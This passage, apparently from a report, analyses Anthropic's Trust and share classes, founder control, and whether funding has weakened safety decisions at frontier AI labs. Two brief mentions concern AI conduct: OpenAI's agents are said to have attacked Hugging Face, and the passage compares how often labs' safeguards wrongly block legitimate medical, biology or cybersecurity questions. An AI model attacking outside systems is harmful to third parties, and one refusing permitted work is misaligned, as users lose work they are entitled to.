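In June 2026, before the founders' plans for their own voting share became known, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that favored Anthropic's arrangement over OpenAI's. According to the paper, however, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the Trust, a power Fortune called a "kill switch".

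### A majority with an empty seat

The Trust's right to elect four of the seven directors dates from February 2026, according to Zinner. In April Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. He joined Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, former Trump White House official Chris Liddell and technology executive Jay Kreps. Anthropic had not said who appointed Liddell, but loops concluded by elimination that the Trust must have.

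Kreps resigned in May, and loops presumes the reason was a conflict of interest. The Trust's four directors had therefore served together for less than seven weeks.

The Trust had still not replaced Kreps by 7 October. During those months the board had six directors. The Trust had elected three, and the others were the chief executive, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, and the investors' director, Yasmin Razavi. The charter let Dario Amodei break ties, so he could have decided whether to delay a model if the Trust's three directors had wanted to and the other three had not.

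He could not have used this power in a vote where he had a conflict of interest, such as one on his own dismissal. The Trust's directors might then have won three to two. So the empty seat mattered more for product decisions than for a dismissal like Sam Altman's.

Anthropic's S-1 allows for vacant board seats. Anthropic describes the Trust's directors as a majority of the board's "authorized" members, a count that includes empty seats. The trustees can therefore lose their majority of sitting directors by taking a long time to fill a seat. A careful search may well take months, and the vacancy is dangerous if a dispute breaks out during that time.

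Zinner notes in a diagram of the structure that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. If the approval must come from someone outside the Trust, that party can keep the seat empty by refusing, and the board would again have three directors from each side. The Trust therefore has less freedom in choosing the fourth director, whom it needs for a majority, than in choosing the other three.

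### The trustees

The Trust has places for five trustees. At the time of the October S-1 it had four, whom Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, described:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative and was once a managing director at GiveWell, which evaluates charities.
- Richard Fontaine leads a national security think tank, the Center for a New American Security.
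- Ben Bernanke chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis.
- Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security as a member of the JASON group.

When Anthropic announced Bernanke's appointment in July, it wrote that the trustees held no equity in the company and were independent of its management and investors (Anthropic, 2026). The trustees would personally lose nothing if a six-month delay cut Anthropic's value by a third.

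Pay can also affect trustees' independence. A fixed fee would not give them an interest in the share price, but a large one might make them want to keep their positions. Terms last only one year, but trustees can renew them without limit.

Only the current trustees choose new trustees, by majority vote. This should protect a trustee who annoys the founders, as long as the other trustees support him. But trustees who have become too comfortable with the company can also keep choosing people like themselves.

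The trustees must give advance notice of an appointment to the board's Nominating and Governance Committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and the chief executive's sister, sits on that committee, and that she may do so because Anthropic is a controlled company. The notice requirement doesn't include a veto, but it gives a founder time to object before the trustees choose someone who would help to supervise her.

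Short terms also let the membership change quickly. Anthropic had announced the appointment of the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, and Shah praised his knowledge of law, governance and international affairs. Cuéllar was not among the four trustees Lichtenberg listed in October.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the Trust still looks like a "good governance body, not an AI safety body". The trustees' backgrounds support his view, as Anthropic names AI safety first among their fields of expertise, but none of the four made a career in it. If they had to judge a technical argument between Anthropic's researchers and its executives, they would therefore have to rely on one side or the other to explain it.

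On the other hand, much of a trustee's job is to choose directors and resist pressure. As a former central banker, Bernanke has experience making unpopular decisions while markets and politicians complain, so he may be better prepared to resist pressure than most AI researchers.

The rule against owning stock applies to the trustees but not necessarily to the directors they elect, so the trustees can choose a director who has a financial interest.

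### The five classes of shares

Anthropic divided its shareholders into five classes for the listing. Its October 2026 S-1 describes what each class can do, and Zinner confirmed the main terms from the final prospectus.

| Class | Holder | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and other ordinary shareholders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
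| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires it | Yes |
| T | The Trust, which has one share | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| F | The founders' company, which has one share | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

The general vote elects the three directors whom the Trust does not choose. It also decides other questions that go to shareholders, including most proposals from investors.

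The founders' company could pass an investor's proposal for a new policy by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A shareholder voted against it. Anthropic warned investors in the S-1 that Class A holders would generally be unable to affect the result of any vote "regardless of how they vote".

In practice the founders' advantage is larger, because they also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg put their holdings at about 240 million shares each, or 1.68 billion for all seven. At $83 a share, a valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares in total. Amazon, Google and a charitable fund own at least 32% of these as Class N shares, which leaves no more than about 12.2 billion in Class A. The founders therefore have at least

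*50.1% + 49.9% × 1.68 ÷ 12.2 ≈ 57%*

of the general vote. Yet they own only about 9% of the company.

Issuing more Class A shares cannot reduce the founders' company's 50.1% of the vote. If Anthropic doubled the number of Class A shares, each existing one would carry half as much of the remaining 49.9%. A Class N share generally becomes Class A when an unconnected buyer acquires it, so if a business partner such as Amazon sold its shares, the buyer would gain votes that Amazon never had. This would reduce the other Class A holders' voting power, but not the founders' company's.

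The charitable fund holds 846.8 million Class N shares, worth about $70 billion at the offer price. Anthropic set up the fund to give to nonprofits or support the company's mission in other ways. The shares have no vote, so they give whoever directs the fund no extra influence over the board.

### How the founders use their share

The founders' company, which Anthropic calls the Founder LLC, has seven members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish. Ben Mann is not a member. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it was "still fair" to call him a co-founder.

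It takes four of the seven founders to decide how to vote the Class F share, and those four would together own about 5% of Anthropic. The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* put Dario Amodei's holding before the listing at about 2%, so the founders could not have kept control through ordinary shares.

If a majority of the founders cannot agree, the Class F votes are divided in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left and the other six split three to three over a board candidate. If 70% of Class A votes go to the candidate, 70% of Class F votes do too, and the candidate wins with 70% overall. A group of investors who had no power when the founders agreed would then decide the election.

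This gives the founders a good reason to settle their differences in private. A deadlock should also be rare while all seven remain, because seven people voting on a yes-or-no question can only fail to reach a majority if someone abstains.

Many technology companies give their founders extra votes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in America in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The extra votes usually belong to the founder's own shares, so a founder who sells those shares loses the votes. Class F has no such link, so a founder can give away 98% of their Anthropic stock and still have the same say over the 50.1%.

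Ritter also found that technology companies with several classes of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class lagged by 2.4 points. This is poor evidence that founder control improves a company, because investors accept weak voting rights most readily from the companies they most want to own, and those companies may have done better under any structure.

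### What happens as founders leave

The Class F share disappears once the founders' company has been down to fewer than three of its seven members for 90 days, so five founders would have to leave before the public gained a real vote.

Before that point, if only three founders were left, two of them would form a majority and direct 50.1% of the general vote. If the three included the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, those two could choose three of Anthropic's directors on their own.

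After the share disappears, Class A holders would elect those three directors, and the board would divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms. If one of the general seats fell into each group, an investor would need to win votes at three annual meetings to replace all three directors. KSL notes that companies once favoured this arrangement as a defence against hostile takeovers, but that large American companies have mostly abandoned it because it makes boards less responsive to shareholders.

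The Trust's share does not expire. Mowshowitz is right that once enough founders have left, the trustees would face no single shareholder with a majority of the general vote. His conclusion that the Trust will then run Anthropic is too strong, because the Trust cannot manage the company.

Anthropic has also prepared for someone outside the Trust acquiring the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. That would be much weaker protection than the Trust, because a hostile owner could choose directors who interpreted the purpose to suit themselves, and the law gives directors of a public benefit corporation a lot of room to do so.

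### Founders and employees against the Trust

The founders' general votes do not let them elect or remove the Trust's four directors, but a power they share with employees might still let them overcome the Trust. Mowshowitz lists this among his ten main findings from the S-1, saying that the founders can "overrule" the Trust if employees side with them.

Class E appears to be the employees' part of this mechanism. Popular AI describes its votes as covering "specified protections", and the cover of the S-1 mentions "certain limited matters". Neither phrase specifies how large a majority of employees the founders would need. Mowshowitz's one-sentence finding also does not distinguish between reversing a particular decision by the trustees, changing the Trust's rules and abolishing it. His reading is good evidence that a joint power exists, but not of how difficult it would be to use.

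The size of the majority required could decide an ordinary dispute. Suppose the Trust elects a director who wants to slow the release of new models, and the founders object. If the founders need half of the employees' votes, a popular chief executive could probably get them, but if they need 85%, a minority of just over 15% could block them. A minority that large is plausible because many of Anthropic's researchers joined out of worry about AI.

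In a crisis, even a high voting threshold might not protect the Trust. Almost all of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return, though signing a letter is a smaller commitment than casting a formal vote. If the trustees tried to remove Dario Amodei and the staff feared that the company would collapse, the founders might still meet almost any threshold short of unanimity.

Class E would make such a revolt orderly. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave for Microsoft, but Anthropic's could help the founders prevail without threatening to leave. That would do less damage to the company and make it easier for employees to oppose the trustees, since nobody would have to risk a job.

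Employees hold Class E shares alongside ordinary stock, and the ordinary stock gives them a financial interest in the result. Most of Anthropic's staff had kept their stock when they could have sold it that spring, so many would vote with a large part of their savings at stake.

The founders also manage Anthropic's employees and decide whom to hire and promote, and therefore who gets a Class E vote. There is no sign that they have chosen staff with such a vote in mind, but a fast-growing company can change the makeup of its voters within a year or two.

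Employees' votes can also protect the Trust, because if the founders need the staff's agreement, they cannot overrule the trustees on their own. The rule reported for the period before November 2025 gave employees no separate role. A founder who wanted to abandon the company's safety commitments would now have to justify this to employees, who are the people most likely to know what those commitments involved.

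The Class F share also makes it harder for investors to remove the Trust. If Anthropic had kept a 75% threshold and counted the general vote towards it, all the public investors together would be unable to reach 75% without the founders. The founders, who start with 50.1% of the votes, would need another 24.9 percentage points, or about half of the Class A votes. Either group could therefore stop the other from removing the Trust.

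### Protection from investors, or power for insiders?

Anthropic presents the founders' share as protection for its mission. In its S-1, the company calls the founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to the Reuters report in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026).

The argument for Class F is strongest when the threat is a takeover or a campaign by unhappy shareholders, because a public company cannot choose who buys its stock. Without Class F, a group of funds that wanted faster growth could win all three general seats on the board and use them to press the Trust's directors. Class F prevents the funds from winning any of those seats unless most of the founders agree or the founders are deadlocked.

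A sale of Anthropic by merger would normally need approval from both the board and the shareholders. The Trust's directors can block it on the board if all four seats are filled, and the founders can block it in the shareholders' vote. A buyer who wanted Anthropic's models but did not share its caution would therefore have to persuade both groups.

Besides voting, investors can put financial pressure on Anthropic by selling their shares, which lowers the price for everyone else. Class F does not stop the price from falling, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and harder to keep staff who could earn more elsewhere. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on the company's structure. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) found that the filing left the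 company "wiggle room" in its commitment to humanity's benefit.

On a less favourable interpretation, Anthropic has moved power from outside investors to insiders with the same financial interests. Before the listing, holders of common stock elected two directors and investors elected a third. The founders' company can now decide all three elections. If Mowshowitz is right, the founders have also gained a way to bypass the trustees that depends on employees instead of investors.

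The founders' wealth makes this a serious concern. At the offer price, each founder's 240 million shares were worth about $20 billion. Dario Amodei was paid nearly $18 million in 2025, so a 1% change in the share price changes his wealth by about eleven times that amount. A founder who votes to delay a product may lose more money than almost any outside investor would.

Each of the seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their stake, which would leave about $4 billion. A 10% fall in the share price would then cost a founder $400 million instead of $2 billion. A founder could afford to lose $400 million, which is a good reason to think personal greed will not decide every vote.

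The pledges do not remove the founders' financial interest altogether. A founder who plans to give $16 billion to fight disease has a charitable reason to care about the share price, as do the directors of OpenAI's Foundation. Even if founders gave away every share, they would still care about their own authority and reputation, which gives them reason to resist trustees who think the company needs a different leader.

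Both interpretations are partly right, because they concern different disputes. Class F lets the company stay cautious when outside investors want something that the founders think is dangerous. The founders' votes offer no protection when they agree with investors that a product should go on sale, and the Trust is the only party with no money at stake.

The Trust is strong in that second kind of dispute only if its four seats are full, its directors agree with one another, and enough employees refuse to help the founders overrule it. Trustees who want to hold back a profitable product would therefore need to explain the danger to Anthropic's staff before the founders asked employees for their votes. OpenAI's directors did not give their staff such an explanation in 2023.

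## Evidence on whether ownership and funding change safety decisions

Investors and staff helped reverse OpenAI's dismissal of its chief executive in 2023, but the investigation that followed found that the dismissal had not been about product safety. It is much harder to tell whether money has ever changed a safety decision, such as how long to test a model or whether to release it.

### What would count as evidence

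The best evidence would be internal company records, such as minutes or emails showing that directors preferred a safer option and gave it up because of the cost. Companies keep such records secret unless a court orders disclosure, and much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's board comes from Musk's lawsuit.

Without documents, researchers have to compare companies. If a developer got a new owner and soon began to test its models less, while its competitors tested as much as before, the new owner would be the likely cause. But researchers have few companies to compare. Only a handful build frontier models, and Fortune counted only three companies in any industry, including the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that had given a guardian of their mission the power to override investors.

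Competition makes comparisons even harder. If every developer cuts its testing because the others have, they will all look alike, even though each made the cuts under financial pressure.

Outsiders can also fail to notice when a developer is being cautious. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend its two most powerful models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay from that month, points out that such a suspension is hard to tell apart from a voluntary pause. Outsiders would have even less evidence of caution if a developer quietly decided not to build a model.

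### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders then spent years asking for an independent legal structure, possibly one that nonprofits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind had little bargaining power because it depended on Google for funding and computing power.

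The failed talks show that Google would not give up control, but not that it has since overruled DeepMind on safety. Google did drop its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI. Critics can point to the value of defence contracts, but they can only infer that the contracts motivated the change.

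Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can ignore impatient investors, but nothing obliges him to use that freedom for safety. A week before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked an audience whether they would rather get their technology from a nonprofit or from a company that one person controls. *Non-profit motives* interprets this as an implied criticism of companies like Meta.

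Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation in Nevada. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was fighting OpenAI over its mission. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February 2026 and then went public. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* had said that three American companies might each list at more than $1 trillion that year.

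xAI might seem to offer a before-and-after test of PBC status, but it is a poor one. The company was about a year old when it dropped the status and had not yet published a safety framework that it could weaken.

### Do safety practices follow ownership?

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, asks outside experts to grade developers for its *AI Safety Index*. The table gives the results from December 2025, on a scale where a C is worth 2 points. It also shows which developers signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in summer 2025.

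| Developer | Who has most control | Grade | Score | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust that can elect most directors | C+ | 2.67 | Signed |
| OpenAI | A nonprofit foundation | C+ | 2.31 | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where two founders hold most votes | C | 2.08 | Signed |
| xAI | Elon Musk | D | 1.17 | Signed the safety chapter only |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | D | 1.10 | Refused |

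Of the five developers, the two with a mission guardian ranked first and second. If ownership made no difference and the order were random, this would happen one time in ten. The index's experts also give credit for a company's governance structure, so part of the result follows from how the index is scored.

Google DeepMind scored 0.23 points below OpenAI but almost a full point above Meta. Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, and Meta are both listed companies that are controlled by their founders and earn most of their revenue from advertising, so their form of ownership cannot explain the larger gap.

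Disclosure follows ownership even less closely. Stanford's *Foundation Model Transparency Index* of December 2025 scored xAI 14 out of 100 and gave the top score, 95, to IBM, an ordinary listed company. IBM sells to large businesses that want to know what they are buying. In 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety documentation, and xAI released Grok 4 without any. But OpenAI, controlled by a nonprofit, also released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

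By September 2026, Anthropic, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, sounded less cautious than OpenAI. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic said that its new models would interrupt medical and biology questions 85% less often, and that some users would see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions. OpenAI warned customers that its new safeguards might stop legitimate work.

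A commercial motive is plausible because Anthropic was about to publish its prospectus. But a filter that blocks fewer harmless questions may be just as good at catching dangerous ones, and OpenAI had its own reason to sound cautious after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Safety frameworks that became looser

Frontier developers publish frameworks listing the dangers they test for and what they will do if they find them. In September 2023, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development if its models' capabilities outpaced its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", a set of goals against which the company grades itself.

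Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, told TIME that it would not help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors continued. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic was valued at around $4 billion when it made the promise. In the month it dropped the promise, it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion.

The timing is weak evidence that funding influenced the change, because Anthropic's valuation rose so steadily that a change at almost any time would have come soon after a funding round. Its policy also required the board to approve revisions after consulting the Trust, so people with no shares had a chance to object, though nobody has reported that they did.

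Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*). But the board and the Trust must both approve the assessment if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk other developers already create.

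Commercial pressure makes that claim especially tempting, since a company can use it to justify matching almost anything a competitor does. It makes sense to require the trustees' approval when a company relies on that claim. But executives draw up the plans, and they can avoid the extra approval by using a different argument.

OpenAI loosened its own framework in April 2025. It may now relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable ones, as long as it first confirms that the risk has changed and announces that it is relaxing them. Google DeepMind similarly wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other developers adopted them.

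OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have very different owners, but all three made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors do. Competition explains this similarity better than any particular kind of ownership does.

Money is still part of that explanation, because a developer that falls behind may lose its customers and then its funding. A laboratory funded by a large endowment could fall behind and still keep operating. None of the three has such an endowment, so their behaviour isn't evidence of what a laboratory with one would do.

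Some critics think Anthropic's strategy had shifted much earlier. The forum discussion *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarizes one such argument, that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that they would not push the frontier, and then released Claude 3 Opus. Even if those people remember correctly, their recollections show only that the strategy changed and don't establish who wanted the change.

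Anthropic can revise its Responsible Scaling Policy because the policy is voluntary. The company says it keeps a separate framework to comply with SB 53, California's law on frontier AI.

### The computing power promised to superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Both leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests.

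Leike wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024). Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI never published how much computing power Leike's team got.

OpenAI's promise could mean either a fifth of its 2023 computing capacity every year or a fifth in total over four years, which averages 5% a year. Fortune's sources thought OpenAI had missed even the lower figure.

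The financial link is more direct here than in the changes to safety frameworks, since OpenAI could train or run products it sold on any chips the team did not get. But other researchers wanted the same chips for work with no immediate buyer, and no published document gives revenue as the reason for a refusal. There is also no sign that OpenAI's board tried to enforce the promise, before or after November 2023.

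About half of OpenAI's safety staff had left by August 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who had refused to sign an exit agreement, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on AGI risks, and of the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying teams. The change of directors in November 2023 strengthened his worries about OpenAI's culture but cannot be their only cause, because they began earlier.

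### The dismissals of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that its decision was unrelated to safety concerns or speaking out. Chan (2026) noted in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company gave no further specifics.

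The three denied mishandling information. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its "near-term interests" as a corporation.

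Those interests may not have been strictly financial, since OpenAI may have wanted to protect trade secrets, avoid further embarrassment or limit its legal exposure. It had ruled out a 2026 stock market listing nearly three weeks before the news broke, so it is less likely that it was preparing for one, though it was discussing a new private funding round. A financial motive is therefore an inference, and OpenAI's account gives too little detail to confirm or refute it.

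The researchers addressed their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee, among other groups, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the dismissals beforehand or looked into them afterwards. The committee can stop a model's release, but that power is less useful if staff are afraid to warn it.

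OpenAI had previously dismissed people who worked on safety. In 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. In early 2026 it fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*.

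Outsiders cannot test whether the six dismissals in two and a half years form a pattern. They would need to know how many other employees did similar things and whether OpenAI treated them more leniently, and only the company has those records.

### What Anthropic told its investors

On the cover of its S-1, Anthropic warns investors that, as a public benefit corporation, it must weigh other interests against their financial interests. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that roughly 94 of the filing's 300 or so pages deal with risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

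These warnings do not commit the directors to anything. Companies list risks partly so that shareholders cannot later claim they weren't warned. The S-1 would weaken an investor's lawsuit over a delayed model, but a member of the public could not use it to demand a delay.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it regardless of what other developers do, but will slow down only if the whole industry does. A company also uses an S-1 to sell shares, so a reassuring tone is weak evidence of how the directors would act in a crisis.

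Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told the Associated Press that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Anthropic faced such a test in early 2026, when it refused to let the US government use its models for all lawful purposes because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February that he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

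The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million, about 1.2% of the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz gives as Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a greater threat because it could scare off other customers. Anthropic largely won in a district court in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic warns in its S-1 of lasting harm to its reputation however the case ends.

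This is the clearest public case of a frontier developer accepting a financial loss for a position on safety, and it happened in the year Anthropic was preparing to list. Axios had suggested that some investors might discount the stock because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a status to which the dispute had arguably drawn attention. Investors instead paid more than the expected price range. The case shows that executives who own a lot of stock will sometimes give up money, but it doesn't show that a disinterested trust made them do it, because there is no public account of the trustees or the board deciding the matter.

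The Trust may also be weaker in a dispute because it can't fill one of its four seats on its own. The Associated Press reports that the trustees need the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, to appoint or remove that director.

### Evidence from other industries

Researchers can measure the effect of ownership much better in industries with thousands of companies. In *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and colleagues (2021) studied American nursing homes bought by private equity funds. These homes admitted healthier patients, so simply comparing death rates would be misleading. To account for this, they used the distance between patients and nursing homes, which affects where patients go but should not otherwise affect their survival. Among patients whose choice of home depended on distance, private equity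 ownership raised short-term deaths by about 11%.

Private equity ownership can also make some harms less common. *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2021) compared injury records before and after buyouts of listed American companies and found a large and lasting fall in worker injuries. The results may differ from those for nursing homes because an injured worker costs the employer money in insurance and lost time, while a nursing home can save money on staff without patients' families noticing. Many of the harms people fear from AI would fall on people outside the company, so nursing homes are the closer comparison.

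Funding can affect safety even when the owners stay the same. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) found that injury rates rise when companies carry more debt or lose cash flow, and fall when they receive extra cash. If AI developers behave similarly, the money from Anthropic's listing should make it easier for the company to be cautious.

A stock market listing may make a company less careful about safety. *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms* (Shive and Forster, 2020) used American greenhouse gas data from 2007 to 2016 and found that independent private companies were less likely to pollute and to incur environmental penalties than similar listed ones. But private companies with financial backers did no better than listed companies. Anthropic already had such backers, so this evidence gives little reason to expect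 that going public would make it less careful.

Controlling families may restrain a company from causing harm. *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures* (Berrone, Cruz, Gomez-Mejia and a colleague, 2010) compared 194 listed American companies that had to report their emissions. The family-controlled companies had better environmental records, particularly when their operations were concentrated in one area. This may be because families care what their neighbours think. If so, there is less reason to expect similar restraint from an AI company's founders, whose customers and possible victims live all over the world.

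Independent directors help only if they can understand the business. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2010) compared companies that new American rules in the early 2000s forced to add outside directors with companies that already had enough. Performance improved where outsiders could easily learn about the company and worsened where they could not. This fits Aghion and Tirole's theory, and frontier AI developers are among the hardest businesses for an outsider to understand, but the study measured financial performance rather than safety.

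There is much less evidence on public benefit corporations. The publicly traded ones, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic and do nothing as dangerous. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, found very little litigation over the duties of public benefit corporations' directors. It also reviewed research on foundation-owned companies, mostly in Europe. These companies tend to be profitable, and some separation between the foundation's directors and the company's managers seems to protect the mission. OpenAI has little of that separation because the boards of its foundation and its company overlap heavily.

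### Hart and Zingales on "amoral drift"

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales have a theory of how companies lose their social aims even when most of their shareholders share those aims. In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), they imagine a buyer who offers a high price for a "clean" company because he plans to make it "dirty" and more profitable. Shareholders dislike the harm, but each feels responsible for it only so far as her own shares might decide the outcome. In a simple version, a shareholder sells if

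*g > λ · H · p*

where *g* is what she gains by selling, *H* is the harm to society, *λ* is how much she cares about a dollar of that harm compared with a dollar of her own, and *p* is the chance that her decision settles the matter.

Suppose a clean company has a million shares, and a buyer who would turn it dirty offers $10 per share more than the shares are worth if it stays clean. The change would do $30 million of harm, and each shareholder cares about that harm half as much as about her own money. A single owner of the whole company would refuse, because he would gain $10 million but count the harm as a $15 million loss. A woman with 100 shares would gain $1,000. If she has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the outcome, she counts the expected harm as a loss of only $150, so she sells. Thousands of others like her do the same, and the company turns dirty even though almost all of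 its shareholders wanted it to stay clean.

Directors who fear such a bid may make the company dirty themselves to keep their jobs. They may also do so without any bidder, because they believe the law requires them to maximise the share price. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press a real example of that legal pressure. He said Elon Musk offered so much for Twitter in 2022 that the directors' duties to shareholders required them to sell, even if they distrusted him.

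Little of this applies directly to frontier developers, because the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Trust, and the controlling shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX can all refuse a hostile buyer. OpenAI's board rejected Musk's February 2025 offer of $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets. Hart and Zingales listed foundation-style boards and shares with unequal voting rights among the possible defences, so the theory partly explains why OpenAI and Anthropic chose such structures.

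*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that these defences protect against the wrong people. Employees on ordinary salaries and suppliers waiting for payment usually want a company to be stable, because they lose if it fails and gain little if it does very well. Owning shares gives them a reason to want bigger risks, and unlike ordinary shareholders, they can cripple the company by leaving. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders" and predicts that they will push AI developers towards profit even if no investor has a vote.

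The November 2023 revolt fits this account of who has power, but it is a weaker example of drift because the staff were fighting over a chief executive, not a riskier product. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested do not fit the prediction, although a slow drift could include some acts of principle. The looser safety frameworks are consistent with the prediction, but equally consistent with competition between companies alone.

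Hart and Zingales's preferred remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. In a vote, unlike in a sale, the shareholder's financial gain depends on the outcome, as the harm does. If her vote is unlikely to matter, it is unlikely to affect either, so she has no reason to give the harm less weight than the profit. Anthropic's public investors cannot use this remedy while the founders agree among themselves. The employees' Class E shares come closer to providing it. By the same reasoning, a worried employee might vote to support the trustees in a dispute, even if she would have sold her shares to the highest bidder.

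## Legal and contractual protections for board independence

Hart and Zingales want shareholders to vote on company policy, but a vote cannot stop a supplier from withholding money or a research team from leaving. The table lists seven protections that could address such pressures, and what each would not address.

| Protection | Pressure it removes | Pressure it leaves | Who would enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
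| Public disclosure of funding conditions | Secret terms | Terms everyone can see | Securities regulators, if the company is listed |
| Ban on conditions that name an executive or a board decision | Written penalties for one vote | An investor's freedom not to invest again | The board, or shareholders in court |
| Share sales guaranteed to staff whoever leads the company | Fear of losing the next sale | The falling value of unsold shares | Employees, under their contracts |
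| Limits on what directors and trustees own | Personal gain or loss | The cost of a decision to the company | Whoever appoints them |
| Cash reserve | Urgent need for new money | Resignations | The board |
| Outside right to enforce the mission | Directors' freedom to ignore it | Lack of money to carry it out | An attorney general or another named outsider |
| Government oversight | Dependence on the board for safety | Lobbying of the government | A regulator |

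### Conditions on funding

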